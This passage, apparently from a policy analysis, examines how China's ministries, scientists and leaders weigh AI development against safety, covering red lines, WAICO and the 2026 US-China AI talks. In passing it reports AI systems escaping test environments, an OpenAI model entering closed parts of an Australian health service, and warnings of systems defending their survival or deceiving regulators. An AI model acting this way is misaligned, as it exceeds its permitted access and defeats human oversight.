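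Li, who is in the regulator's own circle, also gave the counterargument that development should come first. Li said that sandboxes and similar arrangements give innovators room to make mistakes and correct them. That approach is sensible for a hospital's scheduling software but poorly suited to the danger described in the preface, where the first serious mistake might be impossible to correct.

The regulator and two of the three ministries have already agreed on human control of AI agents. The opinions on agents that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued together in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the opinions, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and the user keeps the final decision.

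### The scientists' red lines

Chinese scientists have gone further than any official in warning about AI. Wasil and Durgin quote a paper by Peking University computer scientists who thought the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". In 2020 Fang Binxing, a network security specialist, warned of autonomous systems that would harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University compared AI with nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium. Wasil and Durgin describe the scholars who worry about human extinction as an influential minority, but they were looking for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection does not show how common such views are.

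The most detailed proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet. In their 2023 statement, the scientists proposed red lines for AI systems. Every copy of a system that crossed one would have to be shut down, and governments would cooperate to make sure they could enforce this. Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators during training as well as before release. The scientists also asked leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

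At a second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants named five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval and help
- take steps to increase its own power and influence unduly
- help people design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyber attacks on its own
- mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these.

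The Chinese signatories, none of whom was speaking for a ministry, included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, and Zhang Hongjiang, the investor who wanted more resources for testing.

The Beijing statement also contains the closest thing to a compute limit that prominent Chinese scientists have signed. The signatories wanted each government to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Officials would use compute to identify which projects to watch, and registered developers could proceed as long as their models stayed within the red lines. This is much weaker than a cap on single training runs, but a government with such a register would have most of the information it needed to enforce a cap.

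#### Objections to red lines

TC260 included its own early list of dangerous abilities in its 2024 security requirements for generative AI, telling companies to "treat with caution" models that could deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves. Companies can follow that instruction much more easily than an order to shut such models down, which shows how a red line can become weaker in Chinese regulation.

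The duty to shut down every copy would be especially awkward for China. If a treaty had counted an escape from a test environment as crossing a red line, Kimi K3 might have crossed it in August. Moonshot had already published the model's weights by then, and no government could have found and deleted all the copies. OpenAI would also have had to shut down its agents after July, but it could have done so. A strict version of the scientists' rule would therefore require Chinese companies to test much more before publishing a model's weights, and perhaps to keep some of their best models closed.

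The ministries have not discussed this publicly, but they could object that it gives up a proven benefit to prevent a danger nobody can measure well. Xue Lan warned in Hong Kong that developers might not foresee when a model will cross its limits, which would make the danger even harder to measure.

Some people who put development first would still accept a narrow red line. Gao Wen's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals largely overlaps with the scientists' rule against unapproved self-improvement.

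### Where the two sides part

| Measure | The three ministries | Qing Yuan in *Qiushi* | The scientists' joint statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | NDRC and MIIT support it | Supports it | Support it |
| Red lines | No reported position | Supports them without defining them | Name five |
| Shutdown of a system that crosses one | No reported position | Not mentioned | Required, with all copies |
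| Proof of safety before release | No reported position | Not mentioned | Required for the most advanced models |
| Registration above a compute threshold | No reported position | Not mentioned | Supported |
| Compute cap | No reported position | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The main disagreement is over what should happen when a model fails a test. The NDRC and MIIT would want the developer to report the problem, fix it and warn others, while the scientists would make the developer stop. Qing Yuan's red lines also imply stopping, but they are undefined and carry no penalty, so a ministry could decide that nothing has crossed them. Despite their warnings, Chen and the framework are closer to the ministries' position, because they propose more supervision of a technology that China keeps building as fast as it can.

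The two sides also describe the danger differently. In July, the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng named dangers that a government can manage after they occur, such as deepfakes. Extinction leaves no chance to learn from experience, so anyone who takes Qing Yuan's warning of it literally has a reason to act before the evidence is complete. The ministries could reply that limits would certainly reduce growth, while extinction is speculative. That reply is weaker against a narrow red line than against a general slowdown, because a ban on unapproved self-replication would barely affect a steelworks or a hospital.

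Several things may explain why nobody on the Chinese side asks for a compute cap. Compute is China's scarcest AI resource, and a scientist who proposed to limit it would be arguing against the five-year plan and would sound like a supporter of American export controls. Red lines avoid both problems. They apply to a model's behaviour wherever it was trained and, like a high capability threshold, would probably not keep China in second place.

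Red lines are harder to verify than compute limits, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can prove that a model will never deceive them. If tests for dangerous behaviour remain unreliable, supporters of red lines may have to use compute as a rough substitute, and would then face all the ministries' objections. The registration scheme that Yao and others signed in 2024 is already a small step towards using compute this way.

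## How far the development-first view prevails in Beijing

China's ministries and scientists can advise on an AI treaty, but the Party centre would decide whether to sign one. Xi Jinping and the Politburo rarely explain how they choose between competing advice. Outsiders have to judge from speeches, rules and agreements, and they have read these in four main ways.

### Four readings of Chinese policy

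The economic ministries may prevail most of the time. Few analysts say this outright, but Sheehan comes closest in his account of how the leadership turned to the NDRC to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared. On this reading, officials who worry about safety can publish warnings, but planners decide what China builds. The best evidence against this view would be a dispute the planners lost, such as a rule that delayed a leading Chinese model over the NDRC's objections.

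Alternatively, the ministries may have little to disagree about, because the Party centre sets one formula and each ministry repeats it with its own emphasis. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, refers to "Beijing" throughout and never separates one ministry's aims from another's. Helen Toner's remark that Xi's 2025 speech on AI matched earlier Party statements also fits this view. Evidence of real disputes between ministries, with winners and losers, would count against it.

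Other analysts think that China puts development first only under present conditions, and that its leaders are becoming more worried about safety. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by MIRI, an American institute that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, gives the most hopeful version of this view. Sheehan and Singer documented the growing concern among Chinese experts, and Salib and Goldstein think Beijing might accept a deal that did not leave it permanently second. This view would look much weaker if China refused a limit that bound the United States equally, or if it issued stronger warnings for years without placing new duties on any developer.

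The least charitable reading is that China uses safety language mainly for diplomacy, to appear responsible, win friends in poorer countries and embarrass Washington while giving up little. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a policy brief from the University of Łódź in Poland, comes close to this view, and Wong and Fedasiuk allowed that some of China's engagement might be performance. Expensive safety measures at home that foreigners would hardly notice would be evidence against this reading.

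These views can overlap. A government can believe its warnings and still find them useful abroad, and a ministry can win most arguments because the leadership already agrees with it.

### How the analysts reached their conclusions

MIRI collected eleven entries from official texts, speeches, scholars and press reports as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. The most striking speaker is Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations. Ding chairs the Party commission that MOST serves, so his speech is the closest the collection comes to a view from MOST's superiors.

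MIRI also cites a 2024 article in *The Economist* on that July's meeting of the Party's Central Committee. The committee's report listed AI among dangers such as biohazards and natural disasters and, for the first time, called for monitoring AI safety. A Central Committee decision carries far more weight than a scientist's interview. This one came a year before AI Plus, so the leadership evidently saw no conflict between monitoring AI for danger and spreading it as quickly as possible.

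This method is weak because it gathers only favourable statements. MIRI quotes Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, telling the Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The memo leaves out the accusation of technological hegemony that he made in the same speech. It also includes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University as an advocate of trust between the two countries, but in September 2026 Xiao pointed out that slowing China down would benefit Anthropic's business. MIRI quotes nobody from MIIT, the NDRC or MOST.

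Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło labelled passages by theme in the original Chinese texts of 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the United Nations in 2024 and 2025. They then counted how often a passage about AI also carried another label. Only 322 of the 8,451 labels were for AI.

| Theme | Share of all labels | Share of AI's links to other themes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 32.7% | 40.0% |
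| Governance | 7.6% | 29.4% |
| Security | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.7% | 1.7% |

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło emphasise the 40 per cent figure for development and conclude that Chinese diplomats present AI chiefly as a means of development. But these diplomats often talk about development, whatever the subject. Governance stands out more, because its share is almost four times as large when they discuss AI as it is in general. This comparison is rough, since the two columns count slightly different things. Security came up less often with AI than it did in general, which would be surprising if the diplomats were using fear of AI to impress foreigners.

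Complaints about hegemony were also rare, accounting for only seven of 412 links. China therefore did not regularly argue in its UN speeches in those years that an international limit would lock in American dominance, although the Łódź brief quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi saying that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony.

The brief's main conclusion is that China practises deliberate "normative ambiguity". Its diplomats repeat terms such as fairness and people-centred development without defining them, and say little about enforcement or binding commitments. The quotations show that the language is vague, but counting themes cannot show that the vagueness is deliberate. Diplomats from most countries are vague when they want a large majority, and the brief does not compare China's speeches with any other country's. Its material also ends in 2025, before the *Qiushi* essay and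 the latest safety framework.

Basu's essay interprets public documents rather than analyzing data, and it relies heavily on an analogy with the internet. China objected for years to American ideas of an open internet, built its own controls, and exported equipment that gave it influence over other countries' networks. Basu thinks China is now moving from selling infrastructure to rewriting the rules, while the Trump administration withdraws from the bodies where governments discuss them. If so, China has a strong motive, unrelated to the risk of runaway models, to take part in AI governance. That motive could still lead it to accept limits, because it cannot help write the rules while refusing all of them.

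All three works rely mainly on what diplomats, national leaders and scholars said in public. They are useful for judging the Chinese government's position, but they can't show whether MIIT argued against it or helped write it.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, before an audience that included the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. Premier Li Qiang had given the main speech there a year earlier. Xi's appearance suggests that AI diplomacy had become more important to the leadership, though it does not show which way policy was moving.

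Xi asked for a system of supervision to keep AI under human control, including laws, monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. He did not specify a limit on compute or any ability that models must not have. An official at the CAC could cite the passage to demand more testing, and an official at the NDRC could answer that AI Plus already included testing.

The foreign press paid more attention to Xi's remarks on national security. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes his call to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and countries "placing one's own security above that of other countries". China has long made this complaint about American export controls. In Xi's account, Washington cites security to justify holding back a competitor.

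An opponent of compute caps could easily extend the complaint to them. A cap that the United States proposed on security grounds, while keeping its chip controls, would look like another case of overstretching. The complaint would be harder to make about a cap that both countries negotiated and obeyed, since neither would be putting its own security above the other's. The speech therefore gives reason to expect objections to some caps, but it contains no general objection to limits.

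Most of the rest of the speech was about what China would give. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI tool that warns of dangerous weather. He said closer partnerships could prevent "historical injustice in AI". MIIT and the NDRC released their plans for AI ethics and international cooperation on the same day, and both contain similar offers. The ministries were helping to stage a national event, so similar offers would be likely whether or not they had influenced the speech.

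### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The agreement to establish WAICO is the most substantial international commitment on AI that China has sponsored. Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025 but gave few details about how it would work. Shortly before the 2026 conference, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement with China. Membership had reached 38 by November. Chinese state media say the organisation's purpose is to promote global AI governance.

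Ng and Chan mention no limit on compute or model capability in their account of the signing, and the NDRC mentioned none when it set out its hopes for the organisation in November. Those hopes centre on standards and development, so such a limit would be surprising, but only the text of the agreement could confirm that there is none.

Basu had predicted in May that China would use WAICO to form a common position among friendly governments and take it to the United Nations. He also expected WAICO to absorb existing training centres, such as one in Shanghai for the BRICS group of large developing economies. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, sees WAICO as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. These accounts fit the view that China's governance language serves diplomacy. WAICO also suits the economic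 ministries, because countries that adopt Chinese standards are likely to buy Chinese products.

Basu also wrote that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing. The signatures two months later weaken that judgement, although joining an organisation is weak evidence of support if its members have few obligations.

WAICO is weaker evidence of Beijing's position on compute caps than its name might suggest. A cap agreed there would bind China and a group of countries that mostly train no frontier models, but not American laboratories unless the United States joined. Even a Chinese government ready to accept a mutual limit would therefore have good reason to discuss it with Washington rather than in WAICO.

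### The talks with the United States

At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, China's foreign ministry led a delegation that included all three ministries. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement restricted one use of AI but did not limit which models either country could build.

When the talks resumed in 2026, they had moved to a different part of the government.

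| Meeting | Who led for China | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Foreign ministry | First talks between the governments |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | First AI dialogue within the trade talks |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Xi Jinping | Agreement on a further dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xi Jinping | Agreement on human involvement in military decisions, by the American account |

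#### New York and Washington

In New York, He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end and names no other Chinese official, so it is unclear whether any of the three ministries attended. Four days later, the Chinese government confirmed that He and Bessent had led the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The commerce ministry intended to keep the follow-up under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

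He Lifeng ran the NDRC, China's planning agency, from 2017 to 2023. A former planning chief supported by trade negotiators might think about growth and chips before loss of control. Beijing's choice of him is the strongest sign in the diplomacy that economic officials have gained influence since Geneva. But Beijing may have chosen him only because Washington had put Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge, and he was already Bessent's counterpart on trade.

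Having a trade delegation handle AI safety talks could make a limit easier to negotiate. A common ceiling on compute would help China only if it could obtain more chips, and the same delegation could discuss both chip controls and AI safety. But either side could also suspend the safety talks over a tariff dispute.

Later that week Xi made a state visit to Washington. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence", while Chinese officials continued to say "artificial intelligence".

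It is unclear who runs the dialogue for China. On 28 September the foreign ministry said it wanted to stay in touch with Washington through the dialogue, while keeping the United Nations as the main channel for global governance. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it. This suggests that the foreign ministry is probably not in charge, and He's trade team is the likeliest candidate.

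#### The incident channel

The AI incident channel planned by the US and China would let either government quickly warn the other about a serious accident involving its models. Bessent described the channel at a dinner in New York on 10 November and said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

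A week later the governments had still not said who would staff the channel, what counted as a serious incident or what either side should do after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* compared the plan with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. LaRoche warned that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

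In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is hard to say whether Washington should have warned Beijing, since the model was American and the system Australian. An official worried about loss of control would want to know, because the next such model might enter a Chinese system, while one worried about embarrassment would prefer a definition of a reportable incident that excluded it.

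The channel is weak evidence for any one of the four readings over the others. The NDRC and MIIT both support shared warnings, so a government they dominated would agree to a channel, as would one that was truly alarmed or one that only wanted good publicity. The details will be stronger evidence, because a low reporting threshold would oblige Chinese companies to disclose failures they would rather keep quiet.

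The pre-release checks are a better test of how far the development-first view prevails. Bessent listed them on the American agenda, but China's public summary did not mention them. If the two countries agreed on how to test models before release, they would have most of what they needed for a capability threshold. China may have left the checks out because it disliked them or only because its summaries are short.

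#### Shenzhen

In October the US and China were discussing whether to make AI cooperation an outcome of their leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. George Chen told Ng (2026) that he thought progress would be easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, as reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

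According to the Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump listed "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, after farm products and energy.

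Bessent was more specific the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xiong's account does not mention this agreement. If Bessent described it correctly, it extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other major uses of force. China has thus shown some willingness to restrict how armies use AI. This is weak evidence about whether it would accept a compute cap, because the agreement would not require steelworks or data centres to change anything.

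Neither Xiong nor AsiaOne mentions a session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, and as of 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the November round. The commerce ministry, Xinhua and Bessent all described the year's talks without mentioning a cap on compute. Trump would probably have refused a cap. At the summit he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

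Trump's position makes it harder to tell whether Xi is sincere about human control of AI. As long as Washington rejects binding rules, Xi can call for human control without saying what China would give up for it. Beijing has never had to answer a serious American offer to limit both countries equally, so nobody outside the leadership knows whether the ministries would oppose such an offer or whether their opposition would matter.

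The timing is slight evidence that Xi's interest in safety is sincere. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Xi still asked for cooperation on safety, and in the Chinese account his request is not conditional on lifting the controls. The *Qiushi* warning about human survival also appeared on 16 November. The journal's editors may have wanted to prepare officials for a safety agreement, or to make China look responsible just before the summit.

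### Choices that cost China something

Cases in which Beijing gave up one goal for another are better evidence of its priorities than speeches. Between 2020 and 2022 the leadership disciplined China's technology companies despite the damage to investment and growth. Economic officials either could not prevent this or did not try. The crackdown shows that the Party centre can put control ahead of development when it considers the matter important enough, though the control it wanted then was political and had little to do with dangerous AI.

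In the clearest disputes over AI itself, however, economic officials gained ground. The CAC had to soften its 2023 rules on generative AI, and MIIT took over the ethics reviews that MOST had championed. These cases count against the idea that there is no real division in Beijing. They also support the view that economic officials usually prevail, but there are only two of them, and both victories were partial. Companies still have to register and test their models under the CAC's rules, and the ethics reviews became mandatory.

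China's purchases of American chips do not entirely fit the development-first view. In November Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been "a paucity of orders" for it because China was trying to build its own. If Bessent is right, Chinese officials have accepted slower growth in compute in exchange for independence, while domestic companies are rationing their AI services.

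Bessent has an interest in reporting few orders, because they make American policy look less generous to China. Buyers may also have disliked the price or the licence conditions, or feared that Washington would reverse the policy. Still, the episode weakens the simplest version of the development-first view, in which Beijing always wants as much compute as it can get as soon as possible. Beijing will apparently accept a shortage for a goal it values highly. This doesn't show that it would do the same for safety, because self-reliance promises China more compute later, while a cap would limit its compute for as long as the treaty lasted.

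TC260's safety frameworks and *Qiushi* have mainly Chinese readers, and both contain stronger warnings about loss of control than the UN speeches that Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote. This weakens the case that safety language is mainly for foreigners, because a government that raised the subject only to impress other countries would save its stronger warnings for foreign audiences. But the domestic measures seem to have constrained AI developers little so far. No Chinese authority is known to have stopped a frontier training run or blocked a model because of its dangerous capabilities, and Moonshot released the largest open model in the world in July.

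There is good evidence that Chinese officials increasingly discuss and monitor AI safety, but very little that they will accept limits. The ministries' influence is harder to measure, because Xi and the Central Committee themselves adopted rapid AI development as national policy. MIIT and the NDRC can carry out that policy without having to overcome opposition. They would need to win an argument against a limit only if the leadership began to consider one seriously.

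### What closed policymaking hides

Chinese ministries comment on one another's proposals in private. Officials may argue for months over a clause, but the public normally sees only the final document and a list of the agencies that issued it. The Party's commissions do not publish minutes, and ministers are expected to defend decisions they argued against. Sheehan had to rely partly on conversations with people in China to learn what MOST's new role was meant to be.

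Wang Ruomeng's call on 3 November for sharing vulnerability notices with other countries is little evidence of whether the NDRC originally supported the idea. Wang would have said the same thing if the NDRC had proposed it and persuaded everyone else, or if the NDRC had opposed it and been overruled by the leadership.

In a July speech, Xi said that AI should be a symphony of cooperation and not "a solo performance by any single country". MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, had already contrasted a concerto with a solo in March. Xi's speechwriters may have taken the comparison from MIIT, which would suggest that the ministry has some influence. Li may instead have taken it from guidance that the central leadership had already circulated, which would suggest the opposite, or both may have used a cliché. The dates alone cannot settle the question, because Li's public remarks in March may have reflected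 a decision the leadership made earlier.

Jointly signed documents have the same problem. In the joint opinions on AI agents, for example, the CAC may have insisted on the wording about loss of control and accepted the growth measures in return, or nobody may have objected to either. Even the order of the signatures is an imperfect guide, because the agency that drafts a document may not be the one that decided its aims.

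The ministries' silence on compute caps is also hard to interpret. Analysts will read it as discipline if they expect unity, or as a sign that a ministry is waiting for the right moment to act if they expect conflict.

The 2023 rules are informative because the CAC published a draft, so outsiders could compare it with the final text and see which side had gained. Budgets, staff transfers and changes in who leads a delegation are also informative because they are harder to fake than slogans. An international limit, however, may never have a public draft, because governments everywhere keep their negotiating positions secret.

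The AI dialogue could still provide a few clues. Chinese officials might name the department in charge or include pre-release testing in their own summary of a meeting. Xi and Trump expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A Chinese proposal there for a specific threshold would be much stronger evidence of a change than another call for human control, particularly if the threshold would restrict a model that a Chinese company was about to release.
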